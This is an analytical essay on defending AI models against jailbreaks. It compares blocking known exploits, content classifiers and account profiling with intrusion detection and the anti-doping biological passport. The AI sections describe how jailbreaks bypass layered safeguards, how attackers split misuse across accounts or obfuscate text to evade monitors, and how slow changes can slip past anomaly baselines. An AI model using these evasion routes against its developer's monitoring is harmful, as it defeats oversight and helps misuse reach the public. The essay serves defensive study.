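# Should jailbreak defence move from blocking known exploits to profiling anomalous use?

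## Detecting misuse by known signs or by unusual behaviour

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer built it to refuse, such as a procedure for making a chemical weapon or working code for breaking into a company's network. Attackers usually need no special access, because they can send text through a chat window or the programming interface that businesses use.

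AI companies defend against jailbreaks mostly by checking what users ask and what the model answers. They can also watch how an account behaves over days or weeks, and whether several accounts appear to be working on the same thing. People in other fields have asked whether to shift effort from the first kind of check to the second. Network security engineers have worked on the question since the 1980s, and anti-doping authorities faced a version of it when drug tests alone failed to catch enough cheats.

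In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how known jailbreaks affect the safety of models' answers. They gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first plainly and then as jailbreaks, using eleven techniques already in circulation. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues cannot yet explain this improvement, but they suggest that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would be reacting to a known sign of attack, and an attack without that sign might get through.

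### The layers around a deployed model

Developers put several layers of protection around a model that the public can use. The innermost layer is safety training, which adjusts the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, screen the user's input, the answer, or both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once alongside Claude models, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects possible harm, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

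Access controls determine who may use a model, or which version of it. A provider might ask for proof of identity before giving access to a model with strong biology skills, block fraudulent sign-ups, or ban an account. In monitoring after the fact, staff and software review past traffic for misuse that the faster checks missed. Anthropic, for instance, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

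The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts the same measures by purpose. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from gaining access to it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective, since new jailbreaks can defeat a defence that was adequate at launch.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. That rate differs greatly between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques. Reporting the results in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak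 as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The test left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cover only fixed attacks.

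All the defence layers outside the model work only if the developer hosts it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those layers, and no provider sees the traffic. The choice between blocking and profiling therefore arises only for hosted models.

### Signatures and anomalies

Computer security has two long-established ways of detecting intruders. Signature detection checks activity for patterns from known attacks. Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline of normal behaviour, so it doesn't need an example of the attack.

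Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is the classic statement of the anomaly approach. Denning hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so break-ins should show up as abnormal patterns in its logs. The model kept statistical profiles of users' normal behaviour, such as how often they logged in and how much computing they used, and recorded an anomaly when new activity strayed too far from the profile. Denning designed it to be independent of any particular weakness or type of intrusion, unlike a list of known attacks.

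The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the strengths and weaknesses of both methods. A signature works very well against the threat it describes. A rule that looks for a malware attachment called "freepics.exe" will catch it every time, but will miss it once the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature matching also does not record earlier requests, so it misses an attack made up of several events if no single event clearly indicates an attack.

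Anomaly detection can catch new malware because an infected computer starts sending floods of e-mail or opening unusually many connections. But harmless activity can be unusual too. In one of the NIST guide's examples, a maintenance job moves large files once a month. If it doesn't run while the software is learning what is normal, it sets off an alarm when it does run. Analysts often struggle to work out why an alert fired and whether it was right. An attacker can also increase malicious activity so slowly that it becomes part of a self-adjusting profile of normal behaviour. The products in the guide are dated, but these faults come from the methods, and there is little reason to expect AI monitoring to avoid them.

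Anti-doping has a similar pair of methods. A direct test looks for a banned substance or its traces in a sample. The athlete biological passport, which dates from 2009 according to the International Testing Agency (ITA), tracks markers in an athlete's blood and urine over time to look for the effects of doping. Testers can therefore detect doping without finding the drug, and the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Athlete Biological Passport* adds that the markers stay detectable for longer than the substances do. Sports authorities still use direct tests, and *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* describes the passport as a complement to them. The comparison with AI is obviously weak in one respect, because a person can open many accounts but an athlete has only one body.

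### Patching, content classifiers and profiling

AI defenders have three options, so the split between known signs and unusual behaviour does not cover everything they do. The split was also incomplete in network security, where Harang and Mell's *Micro-Signatures* described a detector that belongs to neither type.

Patching means blocking a jailbreak after someone has found it, by adding a rule or retraining a classifier or the model itself. It is the defence most like signature detection and shares its main weakness. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying mechanisms to new wording, much as the malware author renames the file. How much a patch covers depends on how the developer makes it. A rule against one exact text covers very little, whereas retraining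 on hundreds of variants may cover wordings that no attacker has yet tried.

A content classifier judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category, whatever its wording. Unlike a signature, it requires its developer to define the harm but not to have an example of the attack. It also differs from an anomaly detector, because forbidden requests can be common and unusual ones acceptable. Screening answers is useful because, even when the attacker disguises the request, the answer must still contain something useful to them. The answer can also be disguised, though, and Timm and colleagues warn that obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past filters that read only text. They recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals.

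Profiling is a form of anomaly detection that builds up a record of one person, account or group of linked accounts over time. Anomaly detection also includes flagging a single odd prompt without any information about its sender. Anthropic was already doing some profiling in August 2025, when it described comparing signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical patterns of account use. A profile can draw attention to an account whose messages all look harmless one at a time. But it only gives a reason to investigate, since a spike may equally come from a customer who has just launched a product.

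A shift to profiling could mean replacing the other defences or adding to them, since each option can run alone or with the others. As a replacement, profiling would have to stop everything the other defences now stop, including a single dangerous request from a new account with no history. Adding it would be much easier to justify, because it would only have to catch enough of what the others miss to make up for its own errors and expense.

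Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an early proposal written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were leading models, assumed that attackers would keep finding jailbreaks. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, it proposed combining identity checks, automated monitoring, human review of the most suspicious queries, permanent bans, and quick patching of jailbreaks reported online. The monitor could be weak if an attack required many queries. Suppose it catches a competent attacker's harmful query only 5% of the time, and building a weapon takes 100 such queries. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

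That figure depends on two conditions. Each query's chance of being caught must be independent of the others, which won't hold if the attacker finds a disguise that the monitor reliably misses. The ban must also keep out the person, which is why the plan starts with a passport check. Without one, a banned attacker can carry on from another account.

### Monitors with and without memory

A stateless monitor evaluates each exchange on its own, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier exchanges, from one account or many. The difference matters most for distributed misuse, in which an attacker splits a forbidden task across sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless.

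In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding tool against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), who cite this case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built their own distributed attack for research. At modest false positive rates, a standard stateless monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

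Their stateful monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes the suspicious groups to a language model, which checks each group for misuse rather than for unusual behaviour. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a stateless one did, although the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. Some of the benefit that people expect from profiling may therefore come just from checking content across stored conversations, which requires no baseline of normal use.

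### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine and anti-doping, is the share of real misuse that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. The table gives invented counts for a monitor that checks 10,000 accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
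|---|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless use | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are misusing the model, a base rate of 1%. It flags 80 of those 100, a recall of 80%, and 99 of the 9,900 harmless accounts, a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision is 80 out of 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the flagged accounts are harmless. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls further as misuse becomes rarer.

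Lowering the threshold for raising a flag increases both recall and the false positive rate, because it catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. The NIST guide notes that many organisations accept the extra false alarms and the staff time needed to sort them. Either figure therefore means little without the other. For example, the automated grader that Timm and colleagues used to score jailbreak attempts wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, which puts its recall at 76.4%.

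Studies also differ in what they count as a case. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and they count false positives by conversation. Redwood Research set a false positive rate of 0.1% per query. At that rate, a biologist who sends 100 harmless queries has a roughly 10% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming again that the queries are independent. Under the Redwood plan, a flag leads to human review rather than straight to a ban, which makes a false positive less serious for the biologist but more expensive for the provider.

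Patching, content classifiers and profiling all have to pass the same three tests. The first is resistance to evasion by an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows of the defence and changes tactics to get round it. A result against last year's public jailbreaks is weak evidence of this. The second is false positives, the number of harmless users whom the defence refuses, investigates or bans. The third is overhead, which includes computing, delay, reviewers' time, and the identity checks and stored conversations that a long-term record requires. Delay may be the easiest of these to control. Brown and colleagues kept the added delay negligible for about 99% of traffic by sending few requests to the computationally demanding part of their monitor, but the monitor still has to keep suspicious conversations from many accounts in order to compare them.

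## How the athlete biological passport works

Anti-doping authorities relied on direct tests for decades, and athletes learned to get round them. One way was to time the doping. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Injected EPO is detectable for only a short time, but red cells live for about four months, so an athlete who stopped the injections early enough could pass a test and still race with the extra cells. Another way was to take a new drug, which a laboratory searching for known substances would miss. One such drug was "The Clear", a synthetic steroid that came to light in the BALCO scandal in the United States.

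Versions of EPO, testosterone and growth hormone identical to the body's own became available in the 1980s, and *The Athlete Biological Passport* describes them as the reason anti-doping needed a new approach. Finding testosterone in urine doesn't prove doping, since everyone's urine contains some. Transfusions of an athlete's own blood can be harder still to detect, because they add no foreign substance. In 2006, in the case known as Operación Puerto, Spanish police found EPO, steroids and bags of blood stored for return to the athletes who had given it. According to Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, the case turned attention to indirect methods, which look for doping's effects on the body.

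Early indirect methods applied the same limits to all athletes, treating a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) above 50% in men or 47% in women as suspicious. But in research that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 10.4% of elite male rowers had a natural haematocrit above 51%. The limit would have put these clean athletes under suspicion, while an athlete with a naturally low haematocrit could dope up to it.

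In the early 2000s, scientists proposed comparing each athlete's readings with that athlete's earlier ones. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the rules that most international sports follow, developed the idea with medical experts. The 2009 version of the passport covered only blood, and WADA added a steroid module in 2014, according to its *Athlete Biological Passport Operating Guidelines* (2021).

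### Collecting comparable samples

Each athlete has one passport. A national agency and an international federation may both test the same runner, but they enter the results in a single WADA database. One organisation, called the passport custodian, manages the record. WADA's guidelines recommend testing without notice throughout the year, both at competitions and between them.

Laboratories measure haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, as a concentration. Anything that changes the amount of fluid in the blood changes the reading, even if the body has made no new haemoglobin, so athletes have to wait after exercise before giving a sample. On 1 April 2026 the wait fell from two hours to one (Sport Resolutions, 2026). The wait includes at least ten minutes sitting upright with both feet on the floor, according to WADA's *Summary of Major Changes*. The testing officer also records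 circumstances that could affect the blood. The 2021 guidelines list time spent above 1,500 metres in the previous two weeks, blood loss or transfusions in the previous three months, and a sauna in the previous two hours.

Blood also deteriorates on its way to the laboratory. A logger records its temperature, and the guidelines require that three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius, plus the hours between collection and analysis, stay below 85. This gives the laboratory just under 73 hours at 4°C and just under 49 at 12°C. The laboratory analyses each sample twice and accepts the result only if the two haemoglobin readings differ by no more than 1 g/L. The two readings for the percentage of young red cells may differ by up to 0.15 percentage points if either is 1% or lower, and by up to 0.25 points otherwise. Relative to the values measured, these limits are much looser than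 the one for haemoglobin. If poor handling has affected a result, the software leaves it out when it calculates the athlete's limits. These checks are necessary because the passport compares readings taken months or years apart, often by different laboratories, and a difference in handling could look like a change in the athlete.

### What the blood markers show

The blood module has two primary markers, haemoglobin concentration and the OFF-score, and only these can trigger an automatic flag. Two secondary markers provide supporting evidence. One is the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, young cells the bone marrow has recently released. This percentage indicates how fast the marrow is working, and EPO injections raise it. After an athlete stops injecting or reinfuses stored blood, the body has more red cells than it needs and the marrow slows down. High haemoglobin with a low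 percentage of reticulocytes is therefore typical of someone who has recently stopped doping.

The OFF-score puts the two measurements into one number. Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè (2022), in *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, give the formula:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 g/L and 1.0% reticulocytes (young red cells) scores 150 − 60 = 90. If haemoglobin rises to 160 and reticulocytes fall to 0.4%, the score is about 160 − 38 = 122. Haemoglobin adds 10 points to the score, and the drop in reticulocytes adds the other 22. During a course of EPO, the score can fall instead. Haemoglobin of 155 with 2.25% reticulocytes gives 65, so an unusually low score can also be a sign of doping.

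The other secondary marker, the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, combines seven blood measurements. Its developers trained it on data from both doped and clean athletes, and Dragčević and colleagues report that only about one clean man in 1,000 scores above 1. Because it depends on examples of doping, it is closer to a trained classifier than to anomaly detection. The passport therefore uses both approaches, although its automatic flags come from comparing athletes with themselves.

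### How the limits become personal

WADA's software, the Adaptive Model, calculates the range in which an athlete's next reading should fall if they are healthy and not doping. It uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior expectation and revise it as evidence arrives. For the first sample, the expectation comes from the wider population, as described in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. After that, the athlete's own results count for increasingly more.

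A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose that haemoglobin averages 150 g/L across the population. Athletes' personal averages vary with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and an athlete's readings vary around his or her own average with a standard deviation of 5. The first range for a new athlete must allow for both kinds of variation, which together give a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. In a normal distribution 99% of values lie within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, so the first range is 150 ± 29, or about 121 to 179, and a reading of 160 would not be flagged.

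Now suppose that the athlete has had four tests, averaging 142. The best estimate of the personal average is a weighted mean of 142 and the population's 150. The population figure gets a weight of (5/10)² = 0.25, so it counts for as much as a quarter of one reading:

(0.25 × 150 + 4 × 142) / 4.25 ≈ 142.5

The range also narrows because there is less doubt about what is normal for this person. After *n* readings, the standard deviation for the next one is 5 × √(1 + 1/(*n* + 0.25)). With four readings it is about 5.6, which gives a range of about 128 to 157, so a reading of 160 now raises a flag.

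| Earlier readings, averaging 142 g/L | Expected next reading (g/L) | 99% range (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150.0 | 121 to 179 |
| 1 | 143.6 | 126 to 161 |
| 2 | 142.9 | 127 to 158 |
| 4 | 142.5 | 128 to 157 |
| Very many | 142.0 | 129 to 155 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first one or two readings. Later tests narrow the range less and less, and can never make it narrower than the athlete's ordinary variation. The limits can also move upwards. If the four readings had averaged 162, the range would be about 147 to 176, so 160 would be normal and 145 would raise a flag.

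The real software also adjusts its starting range for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and exposure to altitude, according to Dragčević and colleagues. Its calculations require that one reading does not influence the next, which is partly why WADA's guidelines recommend at least five days between blood samples, though testers may return sooner if they suspect doping.

The software raises a flag, which WADA calls an atypical passport finding, when a primary marker falls outside the athlete's individual 99% range. Under the rules in force in 2026, it also raises one when the last few values, up to five, form an improbable sequence, even if each is acceptable alone. The limit for sequences is stricter, at 99.9%. By design, about one normal reading in 100 falls outside the 99% range. If the readings are independent, a clean athlete has a roughly 18% chance of at least one flag on a single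 marker over 20 tests, so a flag only starts a review.

### Steroids, growth hormone and combined markers

The steroid module applies the same model to urine. Its primary marker is the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a closely related natural steroid. The ratio is usually around 1, and it rises when someone takes testosterone, because the drug adds testosterone but not epitestosterone. Before the module existed, WADA treated any ratio above 4 as suspicious.

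That limit affected athletes very unevenly because of their genes. In one study that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 80% of Asian athletes but only 6.9% of Caucasian athletes carried two copies of a gene variant that greatly lowers the ratio. A person with a natural ratio of 0.2 could increase it tenfold and still reach only half the old limit, but that increase would stand out against a personal baseline.

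Four other steroid ratios serve as secondary markers, since some products leave the main one unchanged. The BALCO product "The Cream" contained both testosterone and epitestosterone to keep the main ratio from changing. A sudden change in the steroid profile can also reveal that an athlete has handed in someone else's urine. Alcohol, some antifungal medicines and bacteria in the sample can distort the profile, so laboratories check for signs of them.

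WADA (2023) announced two further additions to the passport, an endocrine module aimed at growth hormone and steroid markers measured in blood, both due at the end of August that year. ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists the blood, steroid and endocrine modules as the three now in use. For steroids in blood, the primary marker is the ratio of testosterone to androstenedione. The endocrine module's primary marker is the GH-2000 score, which combines IGF-I and P-III-NP, two substances in the blood that respond to growth hormone. Before the module started, Dragčević and colleagues pointed out that both substances vary a great deal within one person. This variation widens the Adaptive Model's limits, so a small dose may not move the score far enough to cross them.

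Each automatic flag still comes from one primary marker. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) proposed analysing several steroid markers together in *A multivariate Bayesian learning approach for improved detection of doping in athletes*. Healthy people's markers tend to be correlated, so two values can each be normal while their combination is not. The model estimates these correlations along with each athlete's personal averages. It learns only from normal samples, because confirmed doping samples are scarce, and treats whatever doesn't fit as an outlier. It excludes outliers from the athlete's baseline so that they don't widen the limits for the next sample, but a doped sample that it fails to flag would still enter the baseline.

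Eleftheriou and colleagues tested the method on 229 athletes and reported better detection than with single-marker models. The group included 100 athletes with only normal samples, 100 with unusual samples but no detectable offence, and 29 confirmed dopers. The analysis used 95% ranges, which are more sensitive than the passport's 99% ranges but flag about five times as many normal readings for any one marker. The results make a good case for further trials, but all 29 confirmed dopers already had at least one sample outside their individual limits, so the study cannot show how many currently undetected dopers the method would find.

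### From a flag to a charge

After a record is flagged, an Athlete Passport Management Unit, which administers passports for the custodian, sends it to an outside expert. The expert does not know who the athlete is. Under WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2021), the expert chooses one of four opinions: "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition".

The software flags readings that would be rare in a healthy, clean athlete, but illness can also produce rare readings. Internal bleeding, for instance, might push a reading well below the lower limit. The expert therefore compares how likely the whole record is under doping with how likely it is under normal physiology or disease. For an opinion of "likely doping", the expert must consider doping highly likely and innocent explanations unlikely, or doping likely and innocent explanations highly unlikely.

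Altitude is one reason this judgement is difficult. Thin air makes the body produce more of its own EPO, so a training camp in the mountains can affect the same markers as an injection. Saugy and colleagues reviewed studies of both and found that, on average, injected EPO raised haemoglobin concentration and reticulocytes 1.7 times as much as altitude did, but the effects of very small doses were hard to distinguish from those of altitude. In one of the studies, nine of 14 runners who spent 27 days at 2,800 metres had abnormal passport markers. The testing officer asks for the dates of any altitude training so that the expert can allow for its effects.

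If the first expert's opinion is "likely doping", two more experts review the passport without seeing that opinion. All three must agree, based on the same data. If they disagree, the management unit records the passport as "suspicious" and recommends more tests or intelligence gathering. If they agree, they receive a full file, including laboratory documents, and write a joint report. The custodian then notifies the athlete, who can offer an explanation. Female athletes often attribute a drop in haemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding, but Dragčević and colleagues report that the menstrual cycle has little effect on the blood profile. The custodian brings a charge only if the experts remain unanimous after considering the athlete's explanation.

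An expert can also review a passport that has not been flagged, for example because of a tip-off or signs that the athlete has diluted their blood. The requirement is then stricter. Doping must be highly likely and the innocent explanations highly unlikely.

The athlete is charged with using a prohibited substance or method, and the authorities do not have to identify which one. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2020) requires them to prove the charge to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. This standard does not directly use the 99% limit. A reading that only one clean athlete in 100 would produce does not mean a 99% chance of doping, because that chance also depends on how common doping is and on other possible explanations for the reading.

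The panel can disagree with the experts. The tennis player Simona Halep faced two charges before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). One followed a direct test that found roxadustat, a drug that stimulates red cell production, in a urine sample from August 2022. The other relied on her passport, particularly a blood sample from that September. The court dismissed the passport charge and reduced her ban from four years to nine months.

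WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, which takes effect in January 2027, keeps the 99% range and the requirement that a panel of three experts be unanimous. An improbable sequence will no longer go to an expert automatically, because the management unit will first decide whether it deserves a review. Under the new rules, experts should not assume how or when an athlete doped, since doping "is not always logical", and they can conclude that doping is likely without settling on a scenario. If the three cannot agree but a strong suspicion remains, the custodian may still use the passport with other evidence to support a charge.

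### Using a flag to choose direct tests

Most of this procedure is for cases where the passport itself is the main evidence. But the first objective in WADA's guidelines is to identify athletes who need closer attention, and a flag can do this without meeting any legal standard. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* also says the passport can be used either to prompt targeted direct tests or as evidence of doping.

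In the steroid module, when the testosterone ratio is abnormally high, the database automatically sends the laboratory a request for isotope analysis of the same sample. Synthetic testosterone usually contains a slightly different mix of carbon isotopes from the body's own, so this test can distinguish the two even though the molecules are otherwise identical. If it finds synthetic testosterone, the case goes ahead as an ordinary direct-test violation and needs no passport experts. If the result is negative or inconclusive, an expert reviews the passport. The laboratory normally waits for instructions if the sample contains alcohol or something else known to distort the ratio.

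For blood, the management unit advises whether to test the sample, or urine collected at the same time, for EPO and similar drugs. The guidelines recommend collecting both blood and urine outside competitions so that either can be tested. Abnormal secondary markers can prompt the same advice, although they cannot trigger a flag on their own. The unit may also suggest reanalysing older samples or keeping new ones for longer, in case a better test becomes available.

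The unit can also recommend when to test next. This helps with the short detection window, because testers who know that an athlete's markers have just changed are more likely to arrive while the drug is still present. If the custodian has planned a series of tests on one athlete, the unit may postpone the expert review until the series is complete. If the first sample in a passport is flagged, the unit may ask for a second before involving an expert, because the limits at that point are still based entirely on data from other people.

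## What the passport has and has not achieved

The marathon runner Daniel Wanjiru received a four-year ban without testing positive for a banned substance. *Negative tests; positive for doping* (2022), from New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission, describes the evidence. His 13th blood sample was normal, his 14th showed an unusual rise in haemoglobin, and his 15th was normal again. Three experts, each reviewing the anonymous data independently, concluded that only blood manipulation could explain the rise.

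The case shows that the method can work. Its success rate is harder to establish because nobody knows which athletes dope without being caught.

### Detection in trials

One way round this problem is to give volunteers EPO, so that researchers know who has doped. Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, gave small doses to ten people and ran their blood values through the passport software. Their total haemoglobin rose by 10%, about as much as from reinfusing two bags of blood. Half that increase is enough to improve performance at sea level, according to Saugy and colleagues. The software flagged none of the ten while they were receiving EPO.

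With only ten subjects, the true detection rate could still be well above zero. If the passport caught 26% of people who doped in this way, it would miss all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Saugy and colleagues also point out that the study collected no samples after the EPO stopped, when the typical pattern of high haemoglobin with few young red cells appears. The study therefore shows that someone can gain a real advantage from EPO without being flagged at the time, but a later test might still flag them.

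A trial in cyclists produced a much better result. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% using a passport built for each participant. The researchers had expected the passport to outperform urine tests because it depends less on when testers take the sample. But in one of the cyclists it missed, blood values varied about as much as in a cyclist who had received a placebo, so a threshold low enough to catch the first would probably have flagged the second too. The researchers also warn that sensitivity may be lower in practice, where athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they took them.

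These two results are compatible because the passport's sensitivity depends on how an athlete dopes, which athletes can change. Saugy and colleagues describe athletes moving to smaller doses after EPO tests and indirect methods appeared. Making the passport stricter is difficult because its limits also have to allow for illness, altitude and other natural causes of variation. Dragčević and colleagues note that widening the limits to allow for these makes small doses harder to detect.

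Better markers could ease this trade-off. The study *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* measured gene activity in the blood of 14 trained people given small doses of EPO. Nine of 45 candidate genes changed activity both during the course of doses and afterwards. One of the nine also changed immediately after exercise, so it could mislead testers if an athlete had just trained. Fourteen people are too few to set limits for a whole sport, but the result suggests that blood can show signs of small EPO doses that the current markers miss.

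### How many athletes dope

*Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) estimated how common blood doping was at the athletics World Championships in 2011 and 2013. It used 3,683 blood samples from all the athletes who took part, representing 209 countries. The main analysis was limited to endurance athletes (walkers and runners at 800 metres or further) because they have the most to gain from extra red cells.

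The estimate uses the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, the passport marker that combines seven blood measurements. Faiss and colleagues simulated how the scores would be distributed if every athlete were clean, and again if every athlete were taking low doses of EPO. The simulation allowed for differences such as sex, age, ethnic origin and altitude. They then measured how far the real distribution lay from the clean one towards the doped one. In terms of average scores, this amounts to:

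prevalence = (real average − clean average) / (doped average − clean average)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the clean average is −1, the doped average is +1 and the real athletes' average is −0.64. The real athletes are then 0.36 above the clean average, which is 18% of the gap between clean and doped, so the estimated prevalence of doping is 18%. The method estimates what share of the group doped but does not identify who did.

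| Endurance athletes | 2011 estimate (95% interval) | 2013 estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% (14–22%) | 15% (12–19%) |
| Women | 22% (16–28%) | 12% (9–16%) |
| Men | 15% (9–20%) | 17% (12–22%) |

None of these changes between the two championships was statistically significant. Estimates differed greatly between countries. One country's fell from 74% to 9% and another's from 89% to 25%, while a third's rose from zero to 27%. These figures are unreliable because the teams were very small. The interval for the 89% estimate, based on 19 athletes, runs from 63% to an impossible 114%.

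The overall estimate also depends on the simulated clean population, because no real group of elite athletes is known to be free of doping. For 2011, Faiss and colleagues had no information about altitude training, so they assumed that half of the endurance athletes had recently been above 1,000 metres. If the true share was higher, the method may have counted some natural altitude effects as doping. It may also have missed some doping, since the score does not respond to every form of it. An estimate of 15% to 18% seems a reasonable central figure, but it is more uncertain than the intervals show.

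Surveys give higher figures, partly because they ask about all kinds of doping. An anonymous survey at the same 2011 championships estimated that 44% of athletes had doped. Petróczi and colleagues (2022) later estimated that 21.2% of athletes at that event had doped in the previous 12 months. Both used a method in which chance partly determines each athlete's answer, so no single answer is incriminating. The difference between the two figures is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

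Direct tests, by contrast, come back positive less than 1% of the time in most recent years. That figure is not directly comparable with the prevalence estimates, because it counts samples rather than athletes. Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive performance as a discriminator of doping status in elite athletes*, give an example that explains much of the gap. In it, 21.2% of athletes dope, each for four random weeks in a year. Even if testers gave every athlete one perfectly accurate test at a random time, they would catch only one doper in 13, or 1.6% of all athletes.

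### Evidence of deterrence

Faiss and colleagues expected doping to fall after athletics adopted the passport in 2011, but their data did not support this. The comparison was a weak test of deterrence, because the first championships took place in the year of adoption and organisers had announced beforehand that they would take blood from every athlete, which may already have deterred some from doping. The intervals are also wide enough to include either a fall of several percentage points or no fall.

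Average haemoglobin was 3 g/L lower in 2013 than in 2011. The drop was similar in endurance athletes and in sprinters, jumpers and throwers, who have less reason to use EPO, so it is not clear evidence of less doping. Faiss and colleagues found no biological reason for the drop and corrected for it. Without the correction, the estimated fall in doping would have been larger.

The 2013 figures are also uncertain because the Moscow laboratory analysed those samples. Data recovered from that laboratory later led to many Russian doping cases, mostly dating from 2011 to 2015, according to SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases As Testing Numbers Increased*. Faiss and colleagues, however, report no problem with the blood analyses and say the procedures were the same at both events.

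Researchers have also looked for deterrence in competition results. Hopker and colleagues cite Iljukov and colleagues (2020) among several studies in which athletes' performances changed after new anti-doping measures, including the passport. Montagna and Hopker (2018) describe two older examples in *A Bayesian Approach for the Use of Athlete Performance Data Within Anti-doping*. The world's best men's times over 5,000 and 10,000 metres improved markedly after EPO came on the market, and the best women's discus results got worse after authorities introduced out-of-competition steroid tests in the late 1980s.

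Slower times after 2009 or 2011 could mean that the passport deterred athletes, but there are other possible explanations. Every elite athlete in a sport comes under the passport at about the same time, so there is no comparable group without it. Direct tests improved over the same period, and the discus example suggests that they can have the same effect on results. Bans may also make average times slower by removing fast runners, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Meanwhile, improvements in training and equipment could hide a real deterrent effect.

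Athletes may also have kept doping but taken less. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* cautiously describes the deterrent effect as a "putative reduced amplitude of doping practices". If so, the passport has made doping less useful but not necessarily less common. Smaller doses would also complicate the prevalence estimates, because they bring the average blood score closer to the clean average. The estimate can therefore fall even if every doper continues.

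### Natural causes of abnormal readings

Altitude is the best-studied innocent cause. Dragčević and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Lobigs and colleagues that measured exposure in kilometre-hours (altitude in kilometres multiplied by hours spent there). The rise in haemoglobin levelled off at 9.4 g/L after about 1,000 kilometre-hours, or 17 days at 2,500 metres. Haemoglobin returned to its starting level within two weeks of coming down, but the OFF-score changed irregularly.

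A rise of this size matters even though it is smaller than the range the passport allows. The invented athlete from the previous section has four earlier readings averaging 142 g/L and an upper limit of 157, and would normally have a 0.5% chance of exceeding that limit in the next test. Adding 9.4 g/L to the expected reading raises the chance to about 19%, before the software or an expert allows for altitude.

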